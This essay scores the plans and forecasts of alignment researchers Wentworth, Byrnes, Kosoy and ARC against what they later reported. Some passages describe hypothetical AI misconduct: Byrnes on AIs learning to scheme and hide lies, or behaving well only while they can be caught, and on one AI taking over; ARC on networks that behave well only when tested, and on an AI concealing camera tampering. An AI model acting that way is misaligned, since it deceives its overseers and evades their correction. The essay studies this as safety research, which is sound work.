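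Wentworth's errors about application were all too optimistic. The algorithms didn't appear, the editor didn't work, and the fluid simulator had made no progress by the time he reported on it. He expected the editor to fail but overestimated how much he would learn from the failure.

A reader asked Wentworth in 2024 how the editor compared with the earlier image experiment that had worked "quite well". He replied that the two had succeeded to about the same degree, and that the earlier one had used a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. He rated the later result worse because in 2022 he had been satisfied to "move any stuff in any natural way at all", whereas in 2024 he wanted to move one person's head. Doing equally well on a larger network may be some progress, but a reader of the 2022 post would have thought that application was going better than it was.

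Wentworth says the mistakes that did the most damage were about what other people would do. Much of his optimism came from hoping that the field would find a paradigm and speed up. He expected engineers to pick up his algorithms and interpretability researchers to adopt his view of their problem. Interpretability did grow, but largely by studying language models, which he considers a mistake. He argues that text is already a human summary of the world, so a pattern in how a network handles the word "dog" is only loosely connected to actual dogs. Several commenters who knew the field disagreed, and one thought the laws governing how networks learn were probably much the same for text and images.

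The missing paradigm is partly Wentworth's own failure. In 2021 he sketched two routes to a paradigm, and one of them was supposed to start with his own thermometer of abstraction. Other researchers could hardly reorganize their field around an instrument that nobody had built. The missed algorithms of 2022 and the lost hope of 2024 are therefore partly the same failure.

### Fast theory and slow practice

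In 2022 Wentworth wrote that theory running ahead of expectations while practice lagged was a "potential red flag", because it can mean that a theory is becoming disconnected from reality. He said the gap was small and he was not too worried yet.

Four years later there is more reason to worry. He has not reported a working tool, or a fact about a network that natural latents revealed and other methods missed. In 2024 he wanted a product's users to show him where the theory went wrong, but he admitted that this feedback was not really coming in yet. In 2025 he described checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems instead. That is a real test, but an easier one, because everyone already knows that temperature is a good summary of a gas, while nobody has a list of the concepts in a large network.

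Wentworth can fairly reply that his estimate always gave most of the time to application, and that he expected the first few uses of the theory to be by far the hardest. He points out that once engineers had one working field-effect transistor, other devices followed without much new theory. When a reader brought up the gap in 2024, he said the difficulty had been "pretty on-par" with his expectations. He had also tried an application without enough theory some years earlier, when he looked for a simple probabilistic model in the equations that describe how *E. coli* bacteria steer towards food. The answer was wildly unstable because his definition left out some of the conditions that make a model the right one.

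He and Lorell also test their ideas on hard cases before writing any code. In one set of cases, a solid object is simulated in four ways, including as connected particles and as cells of space that light up wherever the object is. A good theory should identify the same object in all four. This probably catches many bad definitions, but most of the checking is done by two people who know the theory talking it through, and they are the people most likely to overlook its flaws.

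So, on the evidence, the theory could be sound but unfinished, or it could describe gases and coins well but not extend to the insides of a network. Further theorems would not help much in deciding which is true, but a modest tool that worked on an ordinary network would. By his own 8-year estimate, Wentworth has three years left to build one.

### Plans as predictions

In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), Wentworth explained why he works on "robust bottlenecks", obstacles that block many routes, instead of following one plan. A student who wants to be a doctor can treat her plan as a list of things to make happen, because thousands of people have followed the same steps. Someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not, because nobody knew the steps and surprises were certain. Wentworth would have started there with a robust bottleneck, such as being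 able to make prototypes quickly from odd materials. In this approach, a plan is only a prediction of the most likely route. When he stopped aiming specifically at human values in 2022, his daily research did not change, because abstraction was a bottleneck for the other goals too.

Calling a plan a prediction doesn't necessarily make it easier to score, because even the most likely route can be unlikely. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80% chance of going as described, all five will do so only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), even if no other route is as probable. A departure from such a plan is weak evidence against the planner, so neither Wentworth's change of goal nor his decision to leave much of the work on selection theorems to other researchers counts against him in the table.

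Wentworth's dated forecasts (the demo-ready algorithms, the five-year paradigm and the 8-year estimate) are different because they were about how fast the work would go, and he used them to justify his odds of success. Treating plans as predictions gives no reason to excuse these forecasts.

It also makes the main question whether he chose the right bottleneck, and a wrong choice would be hard to detect. He has worked on abstraction through every revision of the plan, and he can say it was the right problem if he solves it or that it is still in the way if he doesn't. In 2022 he did propose one outside check, that researchers with different agendas should converge on a robust bottleneck as they make progress, as Christiano and Garrabrant had. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of the field, lists later work on related questions by Garrabrant and by Sam Eisenstat,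 so some theorists did converge. It estimates that between one and ten people work on natural abstraction full time.

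## Steven Byrnes's yearly reviews, 2022 to 2025

Wentworth wants to find meaningful concepts among a neural network's unlabeled numbers. Steven Byrnes thinks the human brain already solves a related problem, and he spent years trying to work out how. His three yearly reviews, for 2022, 2024 and 2025, contain few dates, so a reader can mostly check only whether he worked on what he said he would.

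### An AI that learns like a brain

Byrnes is a physicist in Boston who began blogging about AGI as a hobby in 2019. In 2021 a one-year grant let him do it full time. His research plan was to study what algorithm the brain runs and apply the answer to AGI safety, and that is still roughly what he does.

Byrnes expects someone to build AGI by working out how the cortex learns, or by reinventing something similar, and not by improving language models. Such an AI would learn by reinforcement, trying things and coming to want whatever its reward function tends to score highly. Its programmers could write any reward function they like. While the AI is weak, they can switch it off if it misbehaves and try a different one. Once it is capable enough to deceive them or escape their control, a bad guess could be catastrophic. Byrnes wants those programmers to have published research showing them which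 reward function to write.

His main evidence that a good answer might exist is that some people turn out kind. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of 15 posts from 2022 that is now also a preprint, he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, contains almost no knowledge at birth and learns from experience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares it to a neural network that starts with random numbers. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes specify. It acts as a reward function, making food pleasant when you are hungry and injuries painful. Byrnes thinks that compassion and the sense of justice also come from it, directly or indirectly.

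Genes can build a circuit that reacts to something small and scuttling, but it is hard to see how they could build one that reacts to the news that Xiu thinks you're cute. You form your concept of Xiu during your life, and your cortex stores it as one unlabeled pattern among a vast number of others. Yet the news makes you feel something, and the same news about Fang might make you feel something different. Somehow the innate circuits respond to the right learned patterns. Byrnes calls the question of how they do this the symbol-grounding problem. A programmer who wants an AI to care about people would face it too, because the reward function would have to respond when the AI thinks that someone is suffering.

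In 2022 Byrnes argued for studying human social instincts. His modest reason was that programmers will need a science that can predict an AI's motivations from its reward function and upbringing, and humans are a real example to test it on. His bolder reason was that programmers might be able to build some of these instincts into an AI. He never proposed copying all of them, since teenage angst and bloodlust, for example, would not be useful in an AGI.

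### The plans and the later reports

| Year | Plan for the year | What Byrnes later reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Divide his time as in late 2022, with about 45% for social instincts | No review, but he later dated his first specific hypothesis to the end of the year |
| 2024 | None published | A "banner year", with a sketch of how compassion and spite might work in the brain |
| 2025 | Think about the big picture, then probably return to social instincts, and probably write a journal paper in the spring | Slow work on alignment itself, some posts on social instincts, and nothing about the paper |
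| 2026 | Continue with alignment, starting with what an AGI with human-like instincts would do | In July, long notes on four months of work on this question |

Byrnes spent nearly all his working time on the introductory series until May 2022, and a new job, two conferences and COVID in his family took up much of the summer. For the rest of the year he spent about 45% of his research time on social instincts, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach. He planned to continue like this in 2023.

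He hoped to solve the problem by thinking up theories of how the instincts work, reading about the relevant parts of the brain, and trying to match the two. If several theories survived, he would look for experiments to decide between them. So far he had mostly been reading, and he still didn't know how any social instinct worked. He suspected that the experiments would be impossible to do on people, but thought that several plausible theories would still be much better than none.

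A reader asked Byrnes whether he would publish what he found. Unlike MIRI, he saw little risk that his results would speed up AGI, and he expected to publish them. He argued that social instincts affect what someone wants much more than what they can do. Some sociopaths, for example, lack the usual instincts and are still very good at handling people.

### The 2024 hypothesis

In late 2023 Byrnes guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired. This gave him a specific instinct to explain, though he had to spend part of early 2024 sorting out his confusion about social status. He spent the rest of the year on how the brain might produce the drive. Many of his leads were unproductive, but one led to an eight-part series on how people understand their own minds.

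His answer, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), starts with crude innate detectors. Some detect spiders, while others detect faces and voices and send a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about another person". A second mechanism learns which thoughts tend to just precede such a signal, then triggers the signal itself when they occur. This is why you get nervous when someone tells you there is a spider behind you.

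The brain also has to avoid learning the wrong associations. Suppose you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. A reflex forces your attention onto the spider, so you learn to connect the fear with spiders rather than Taylor Swift.

Byrnes proposes that a similar trick lets the innate circuits detect someone else's feelings. When you notice another person, your brain briefly stops attending to the state of your own body. If your cortex represents a feeling at that moment, it is probably your guess about what the other person feels. The Steering Subsystem can then reward you if a friend seems happy or an enemy seems miserable. These moments are especially common when someone has just turned and made eye contact with you, and so is probably thinking about you. The same circuit therefore makes you want your friends to feel good when they think about you, which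 is the drive to feel liked.

This theory is elegant, but nobody has found the circuit. By his 2022 standard, Byrnes had gone from no plausible theories to one. He was confident about the detectors and the learning mechanism, fairly confident about the brief switch of attention, and much less sure about the specific instincts. In his 2024 review, he noted that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny groups of cells, most of which nobody has measured.

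### What he planned for 2025 and what he did

Byrnes then put the project on hold "for the moment". He wanted to ask what reward function a brain-like AGI should have, how to train and test it, and what its developers should use it for. After that he would "probably" return to neuroscience, once he had worked out what he needed from it.

He did start with the big picture, trying to find out why he was so much more pessimistic than other alignment researchers, some of whom give humanity a 50% chance or better of surviving superintelligence. This led to two long posts. The first argues that brain-like AGI would become superintelligent very quickly and that a single AI would probably end up in control. The second, *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), argues that alignment is much harder than most people who study language models think, though not quite as hard as Yudkowsky thinks.

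Byrnes intended to write a third piece about worlds with many competing AGIs, including whether defenders could keep up with attackers. He took a lot of notes but was still confused. By then he also expected a single AI to take over, which made the subject seem less important, so he gave up for the time being. At the end of 2022 he had hoped to write a follow-up to an old post on the balance between attack and defence, and three years later he was still undecided whether to change that post.

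He only partly returned to social instincts. He published three posts on them, two of which apply the 2024 theory to everyday behaviour such as dehumanizing enemies and seeking status. A colleague, Seth Herd, found a critical mistake in an early draft of those two, and Byrnes completely rethought and rewrote them. But in October, in *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (Byrnes, 2025), he said he had mostly been taking a break from neuroscience for the previous ten months.

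The journal paper had the only clear deadline in the plan, and Byrnes missed it. He did turn the introductory series into a 200-page preprint, because some people wanted to cite it but couldn't put blog posts in a bibliography. His 2024 theory is also available as a 26-page preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which reached its third version in May 2026. Neither preprint had to pass peer review, and no journal version of either seems to have appeared. The miss is small, since the paper was a side project and he had said only "probably", but it is odd that he didn't mention it in his 2025 review.

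In that review, he summarized the old plan as applying what he already knew directly to alignment. That fairly describes the first half of the plan, since what to put in a reward function and how to test an AGI are alignment questions. But it omits the paper and the probable return to neuroscience, the two parts he had carried out least. He also recalled sensing diminishing returns from neuroscience, though at the time he saw "lots of obvious work" still to do. These changes are small, and he linked to the old plan so that anyone could check, but together they make the year look closer to the plan than it was.

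### Two plans with severe issues

Since at least 2022, Byrnes has had two general ideas for aligning a brain-like AGI. One is to give it particular desires directly, such as wanting to follow the law. The other is to give it a reward function based on human social instincts and let its desires grow out of that. During 2025 he realized these are two ends of a spectrum. He now thinks both have "severe issues", which may or may not be solvable.

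If programmers give an AGI a desire directly, the AGI will keep learning afterwards. For example, an AGI that wants to follow today's laws might invent technologies that no legislator has thought about, and nobody knows what "following the law" would then mean to it. Byrnes wrote two posts on this problem in 2025, and by December he wasn't sure he agreed with everything in the second.

His biggest worry about the other plan is that a superintelligence would have no equals, while human instincts may produce decent behaviour only among people of roughly equal power, living in a human society at human speed.

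Byrnes compared his work in 2025 to "wading through mud, waist deep", while the previous year had felt like zipping down a street. He gave three reasons why neuroscience was easier than alignment. Neuroscientists have already done a huge number of experiments, but nobody can experiment on brain-like AGI because it doesn't exist. The brain works somehow, so a question about it has an answer, whereas alignment may have no solution. And in neuroscience he was usually confused about one thing at a time and understood the things around it.

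All three are good reasons to expect alignment to take longer, and the second also makes the timing particularly hard to forecast. Someone who has lost her keys can estimate how long it will take to search every room of a house, but if the keys may not be there, she could finish the search without finding them.

He also judged the two kinds of work by different standards. In neuroscience, he called a plausible theory with hazy details "huge progress". In alignment, he had two plausible ideas for years but counted them as unsolved problems because he could see how they might fail. He was right to be stricter about alignment, since a mistaken alignment plan could kill everyone, while a mistaken theory of compassion does little harm. But these different standards explain part of the gap in progress he reported between the two fields.

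In 2025, Byrnes got the most satisfaction from understanding how a reward function could produce something other than a ruthless optimizer. He argued, for example, that an AI will learn to scheme if its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, because it can avoid a penalty for lying by not getting caught. He ended the year with *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), in which he argues that researchers think too narrowly about what reward functions can look like.

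### The same goal in 2026

Byrnes said his plan for 2026 was the same as for 2025. He published 19 posts between January and the end of August 2026, but only three came from his four months of concentrated work on the main project. One was a revision of the introductory series, and several were about language models. His post on four kinds of misalignment in language models received about five times as many points from readers as his main report on alignment, so he doesn't seem to be choosing his project for its popularity.

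That report, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), considers what two human drives would do in an AGI. Sympathy Reward makes an agent feel good when someone it likes feels good. By itself, this could lead a superintelligence to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward makes the agent feel good when someone it likes thinks well of it. In people, it grows into pride in being honest or helpful, sometimes when nobody is watching. Byrnes hopes it would keep Sympathy Reward in check.

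He worries about three ways this could fail. The AGI might care about the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or fail to care about people. It might behave well only because it could get caught, which would no longer be a risk once it was far more powerful than anyone else. Or it might respect social norms while gradually changing them until they allowed the heroin drips.

One reader had raised versions of the first two problems in the comments on his 2022 review. The reader noted that people feel a lot of sympathy for other people, less for farm animals and almost none for microbes, and asked whether people behave well mainly because others might punish them, which would be no use for controlling something all-powerful. Byrnes spent two more years on the neuroscience before he seriously addressed an objection that could have made it useless for alignment. He could argue that he needed a theory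 of the instincts before he could answer, and his present answer does rely on that theory. He thinks that pride in one's honesty can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

He explains this with the example of Bob, who might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he already loved wine. Byrnes would prefer an AGI's honesty to develop in the second way. An AGI that wanted certain people's approval would probably learn to seem honest, since that is easier to learn than being honest. But an AGI that hated being confused might come to take pride in finding out the truth and telling others, as Byrnes thinks he did himself.

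His favourite plan is therefore to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would work out how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and explain the options to people. He writes of it, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but the alternatives seem even worse to him. He admits he may favour the plan partly because such an AGI would resemble him. He also points out that people with his temperament disagree about many things, and that humans might ignore the AGI even if it were right.

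Byrnes's plan for 2026 included writing pseudocode for reward functions, finding a way to decide which parts of a solution people could test in advance, and fitting the solution into a sensible larger strategy. The July notes discuss strategy at length. They describe the ingredients of a reward function in words but give no pseudocode, and Byrnes says he is still far from a plan with a list of assumptions and a test for each. He had already written in October 2025 that he felt blocked on testing because it is hard to design a test before there is a plan.

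He chose human personality as his next project. If genes partly explain why some people seek the truth and others say whatever pleases their listeners, a theory of that difference might help programmers decide how strong to make each drive in an AGI. In October 2025 he thought it very unlikely that he would begin before about mid-2026. According to a note from September 2026, he had started but hadn't "gotten very far yet".

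### The verdicts

| When | Plan or forecast | Due | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Keep a similar division of time | End of 2023 | Cannot be judged | He published no review |
| 2022 | The results on social instincts will be safe to publish | No date | Met | He published the theory in 2024 |
| 2024 | Start with big-picture thinking | Early 2025 | Met | Two long posts and an unfinished third |
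| 2024 | Probably return to social instincts | End of 2025 | Partly met | Three posts in a year mostly away from neuroscience |
| 2024 | Probably write a paper for a neuroscience journal | Spring 2025 | Missed | Only preprints seem to exist |
| 2024 | Teaching and outreach when possible | End of 2025 | Met | Two podcasts, a revised talk and a newsletter |
| October 2025 | No work on personality before about mid-2026 | Mid-2026 | Met | He named it as his next project in July |
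| December 2025 | Progress on alignment, or on proving it impossible | End of 2026 | Not yet due | The July notes are already some progress |
| December 2025 | Pseudocode for reward functions and training environments | End of 2026 | Not yet due | None in the July notes |

Most of Byrnes's forecasts that came true were about how he would spend his time. The one about publishing is more interesting because in 2022 he didn't yet know what he would find.

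### Plans made of questions

Byrnes's plans are mostly questions, such as what an AGI with human-like instincts would do. This suits someone who doesn't know whether his problem has a solution, and it leaves him free to follow up surprises. In January 2025 he spent an unplanned week on heritability after reading a book about it, and he says that week has been useful ever since. With a strict list of deliverables, he might have skipped that work, or finished the piece on competing AGIs even after he stopped thinking it mattered.

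Byrnes hasn't estimated how long his work will take, so readers can't tell how fast he is progressing. At the end of 2025 he wrote that he was in "a noticeably different part of the mud", and he had a long list of things he had learned that year. The list is evidence of learning, but he could add to it every year without getting any closer to a solution. Wentworth is behind his 8-year estimate, and readers can see this because he published it.

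Byrnes's own work on social instincts is the closest thing to an outside view on how long alignment might take him. The problem had puzzled him since 2019, and he produced one speculative theory in late 2024, after more than three years of full-time research. He describes that as the easier kind of problem, so a reader might reasonably expect alignment to take him considerably longer, if it has a solution at all.

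He could make smaller forecasts without claiming to know when he will solve alignment. For example, he could give the chance that within a year he will have pseudocode for one reward function he is willing to defend against the three failures he described in July.

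## Two theory programmes: Vanessa Kosoy and the Alignment Research Center

Vanessa Kosoy runs a two-person research group called CORAL. Like Byrnes, she plans her work around questions, but many of hers are precise enough for a proof to settle. She listed them in 2018 and drew up a new list in 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, set out one problem in a 2021 report and has since moved on to a series of smaller ones. Neither reports every year, and they have published few dated forecasts, but a reader can still compare what they said was missing with what they later said they had found.

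### Kosoy's theory of agents

Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that would let people prove that an AI design is aligned, given some assumptions. Her status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), compares this to computer security. A proof that a protocol is secure shows engineers which assumptions they have to check, though it won't protect a user whose password is her birthday.

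Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could describe, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but in 2018 she was more concerned about its other faults. One is that some worlds contain traps, mistakes that nobody can undo. If one of two buttons sends you to heaven and the other to hell, you can't learn which is which by trying them. AIXI also treats itself as separate from the world, so it can't consider that someone might alter its software. And it can only consider worlds simpler than itself, while any real agent lives in a world more complex than it is.

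Kosoy measures learning by regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the reward it would have got if it had known its world from the start. Much of her programme is a search for assumptions under which she can prove that regret stays small.

### Infra-Bayesianism in one urn

Kosoy's best-known answer to the problem of a too-complex world is infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its worst case within the set.

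For example, suppose an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Ann can choose ticket A, which pays $9 if she draws red or yellow, or ticket B, which pays $9 if she draws black or yellow. Ticket B is worth $6 on average whatever the mix, because 60 of the 90 balls win. Ticket A is worth between $3, if there are no yellow balls, and $9, if there are no black ones. An ordinary Bayesian who expects equal numbers of black and yellow balls would value both tickets at $6. An infra-Bayesian compares the worst cases, $3 for A and $6 for B, and takes B.

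It is harder to say how Ann should learn. Suppose she draws a ball, and a friend who has seen it tells her only that it isn't yellow. If she updates her beliefs about each possible mix separately, ticket A is now worth at least $3, because at least a third of the balls that aren't yellow are red. Ticket B may be worth nothing, since there may be no black balls, so she would swap B for A. But the two tickets pay the same on yellow, so someone who always swaps at this point has in effect held ticket A from the start, with a guaranteed average of $3 instead of $6.

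The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by also counting what the ticket would have paid on a yellow ball. If there are no black balls, there must be 60 yellow ones, and B would have won on all of them, so Ann keeps B. Kosoy notes that the rule is equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described in different mathematical language.

Such an agent can work with an incomplete model of its world. For example, it can learn that a certain road floods whenever it rains, assume nothing about the rest of the world, and still have a guarantee that holds whatever happens there.

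Kosoy's 2018 essay already contained the central idea of infra-Bayesianism. It proposed using "incomplete models", which are sets of possible environments, and scoring a way of acting by its lowest expected reward over the set. The essay did not include the update rule or the name, and it did not predict infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

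### The 2018 problems in 2023 and since

The last column marks each problem as solved, partly solved, replaced (by a new version or approach) or untouched. The entries under "Since" come mostly from Kosoy's review of the 2023 report, which she added around the start of 2025.

| Problem in 2018 | State in 2023 | Since | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds more complex than the agent | Infra-Bayesian update rule, and a regret bound for simple repeated choices | More general regret bounds | Partly solved |
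| Traps | No general answer, several new approaches | Some progress on one approach | Partly solved |
| Agents that are part of the world | Infra-Bayesian physicalism, with an odd restriction on values | A proposed way to remove the restriction | Partly solved |
| Worlds that predict the agent's choices | The theory can represent them | | Partly solved |
| Several agents at once | An answer for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss | A new approach that Kosoy calls the most promising | Partly solved |
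| A realistic starting set of hypotheses | Three candidate languages for describing the world | "Still very much open" | Replaced |
| Learning what people value | A new, informal proposal | | Replaced |
| Values of imperfectly rational agents | A measure of how agent-like a system is | | Replaced |
| Hostile agents simulated inside an AI's reasoning | An informal conjecture | | Replaced |
| Self-improvement | Absorbed into work on agents that learn about computations | In-depth analysis "still pending" | Replaced |

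Kosoy has worked on all ten but hasn't completely solved any of them. The odd restriction in the third row is that this kind of agent can't count running any computation as bad, even one that amounts to somebody suffering. She later called this by far the biggest issue with the framework.

It is hard to tell whether replacing one problem with another is progress. In 2018 Kosoy's main method for teaching an AI what people value was delegation, in which the AI sometimes hands control to a human adviser and learns which actions are safe. Kosoy had already proved regret bounds for delegation, under strong assumptions. She also saw that an AI can learn only so much from watching people. If someone refuses to play chess against Kasparov for $100, an AI can't tell whether they dislike chess, don't want the money or expect to lose. Kosoy suggested letting the AI offer advice and see which advice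 people follow.

By 2023 Kosoy preferred a more ambitious design called Physicalist Superimitation. Such an AI would work out which of the computations in the universe are agents, identify its user as the agent it interacts with most closely, infer the user's goals from the user's past, and pursue those goals better than the user could. The design would, if it worked, achieve much more than delegation, but Kosoy described it as informal. She expected it to need a toy model and then a fairly realistic one before anyone could build it. Measured by theorems, this part of the programme had therefore gone backwards, though she may well have been right to give up a provable method that required too much of the adviser.

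The list of open problems can also grow because the theory improves, so counting them can make progress look like a setback. One addition in 2023 was the password game, in which an agent gets a reward only after entering a secret string of bits. A 20-bit password contains only 20 bits of information, but an agent can't learn it quickly because there are about a million possible passwords and it can only guess. This shows that a natural target for regret bounds is impossible to meet, and Kosoy needed a better target before she could prove anything.

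### What can be scored in Kosoy's reports

Kosoy didn't say in either list when she expects to solve anything. The closest she came was ending the 2023 report with "See you all in 2028", with the footnote "I hope". She was fairly optimistic that her programme leads to a solution to alignment, but much less sure that it would do so in time, and said most of the work still lay ahead.

A few of Kosoy's smaller predictions can be checked. In 2018 she expected the way she divided the programme into problems to change, but thought its general principles had a good chance of surviving. By her own account, she was right about both. She also guessed that most puzzles in decision theory would disappear once she had solved some of the other problems. This now looks partly right, since infra-Bayesianism can represent a world that predicts what the agent will do.

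In 2023 Kosoy planned to put considerable effort into recruiting researchers, because she had more problems ready than people to work on them. She has since recorded lectures and mentored students, some of whom wrote up results, but her group, CORAL, has stayed small. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she asked for money to hire a third researcher and raised nothing. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, from funders that included MIRI.

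Kosoy's forecasts about papers have been reliable. At the start of 2025 she mentioned two as upcoming, and she announced one in April and the other in June. The April paper, led by her colleague Alex Appel, supplies the more general regret bounds in the table. According to Kosoy's summary of the June paper, a learner may give several answers at once and counts as correct if one of them is right. Both papers were nearly finished when she mentioned them, so their release is little evidence of how well she can forecast research.

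### ARC's original problem

In a 2021 report, ARC asked how to get an AI to tell people what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, gives the example of an AI that predicts what a security camera will show, to help its owners prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the AI may predict normal footage even though it has worked out that the footage is false.

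Training the AI to answer questions about the robbery doesn't obviously help. People can only reward the AI on questions whose answers they can check, and on those questions an AI that reports what it knows scores the same as one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give different answers only in the cases that matter, when people have been fooled.

The visitor found the idea sensible as philosophy but had trouble thinking of experiments to run on current models. The problem has no deadline, so it can't be scored as a forecast. ARC later wrote that before 2025 it had no particular benchmark for judging its progress.

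### From latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

One approach to the camera problem is to ask why the AI predicts normal footage. Usually it does so because nothing is wrong, but after the tampering it does so for a different reason. A method for explaining a network's outputs might detect the difference. ARC has spent most of the years since then on explanations of this kind, which is partly why Wentworth thought in 2022 that ARC was converging on the problem he was working on.

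ARC calls its explanations heuristic arguments. They estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure instead of by running it on examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the advantage with an AI that causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10¹⁸, so finding one by testing random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ of them. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

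ARC is very strict about what such an estimate may assume. Suppose a network has about a million possible 20-bit inputs, and a rough look at its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets a 1 each time. Sampling would then give an estimated average of about 1. ARC's estimator would include the 100 known outputs but keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, giving an average of about 0.0001.

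That looks absurd for an ordinary network, but training may have produced one that behaves well whenever someone is likely to be testing it. ARC therefore allows conclusions about untested inputs only if they follow from the network's structure. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation of why, and an estimator with that explanation could answer 1.

In 2025 ARC turned this idea into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It states that for every type of network there is an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, is at least as accurate as random sampling in roughly the same computing time. For example, averaging a hundred random runs gives an expected squared error of one hundredth of the output's variance, so an estimator with the same computing time must be at least that accurate. The explanation may be about as long as the network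 and unreadable to people. Because an explanation could just contain the answer, ARC requires it to work on many randomly chosen versions of the question.

Matching sampling would be of little use by itself, since anyone can sample. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even on networks with no pattern to exploit will far outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

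### Random networks and trained ones

ARC began with a geometry problem in which ten random planes pass through the centre of a high-dimensional sphere and one side of each is chosen. The aim is to find the probability that a random point on the sphere lies on the chosen side of all ten. If the planes were independent, this would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. ARC's algorithm adds the planes one at a time and accounts for how they overlap. In 2025 ARC reported that the algorithm was competitive with sampling and aimed to publish the details in the coming months. It had published a general version by the time Winer, an ARC researcher, gave an overview of the programme in 2026.

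ARC also had an algorithm for neural networks whose weights are random rather than trained. It carries averages, variances and more complicated correlations from each layer to the next. By 2025 the algorithm had worked in experiments, but ARC had only a sketch of a proof. In 2026 ARC's Michael Winer called the algorithm one of the "crown jewels" of the approach.

ARC has made less progress on trained networks. In 2025 it was working on a two-layer network with only one trained layer, and reported substantial progress but no full solution. The method for random networks doesn't carry over because it ignores the most complicated correlations, which may be the ones that matter in a trained network. About a year later, Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about learned structure. He said that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure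 would be "a huge red flag".

ARC had previously worked on somewhat more realistic models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, covers experiments in which methods that used a network's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory. That order is sensible, but it means ARC's successes in 2025 and 2026 were on problems further from real AI systems than some it had worked on earlier.

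Winer lists other parts that the full plan needs. ARC has spent very little time on inputs from the real world, though he thinks this problem has become a set of manageable technical questions. He thinks the most neglected part is working out what goals to give an AI. The part closest to the 2021 problem is detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. That work is mostly "on the back burner", and he doesn't think anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work.

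### Christiano's odds

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He defined those goals in a footnote as finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, doing this for models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling.

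He thinks success depends mainly on two bets. The first, which he considers very likely, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. When a simulation of billiard balls gives a surprising result, people nearly always work out why. The second, which he puts at "less than 50-50", is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have both found and explained patterns by hand, so perhaps a search like the one that trains networks could also find explanations.

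Scrambled programs are an obvious problem for the second bet. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what it does. Studying a finished network would be hopeless if it were scrambled like this, so ARC's answer is to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. In the discussion of David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one defender of the approach argued that similar objections would once have applied to training itself. A network doesn't have room to store separately that apples fall and that pears fall, yet training somehow finds the general rule. The comparison is a good reason to try ARC's approach, but weak evidence that the search for explanations will work as well as training does.

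Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. The reasons to fund ARC are the size of the danger and the small number of similar projects, so if ARC failed in the most likely way, that would not show that funding it was a mistake.

That also makes the 10% hard to test. If ARC fails, his Brier score will be a very good 0.01, but we will learn little about his judgment. His other forecast is more useful. He wrote that if ARC's approach doesn't work, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He gave no number for "significant", but the forecast at least means ARC should have something to report in 2027.

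### Open problems and dated forecasts

| When | Plan or forecast | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kosoy's problems will change, but her principles have a good chance of surviving | Met | Both were true in 2023 |
| 2018 | Most of decision theory will follow from solving other problems | Partly met | Infra-Bayesianism can represent worlds that predict the agent |
| 2023 | Kosoy will put considerable effort into recruiting | Partly met | Lectures and students, but no money for a third researcher |
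| Early 2025 | Two papers are coming | Met | April and June 2025 |
| Early 2025 | Kosoy's students will "hopefully" finish a draft in 2025 | Cannot be judged | She expressed a hope about other people's work |
| 2025 | ARC will publish its geometry method in the coming months | Met | It published a general version |
| 2026 | ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time (about 10%) | Not yet due | |
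| 2026 | If ARC's approach fails, this may be clear in 6–12 months | Not yet due | |

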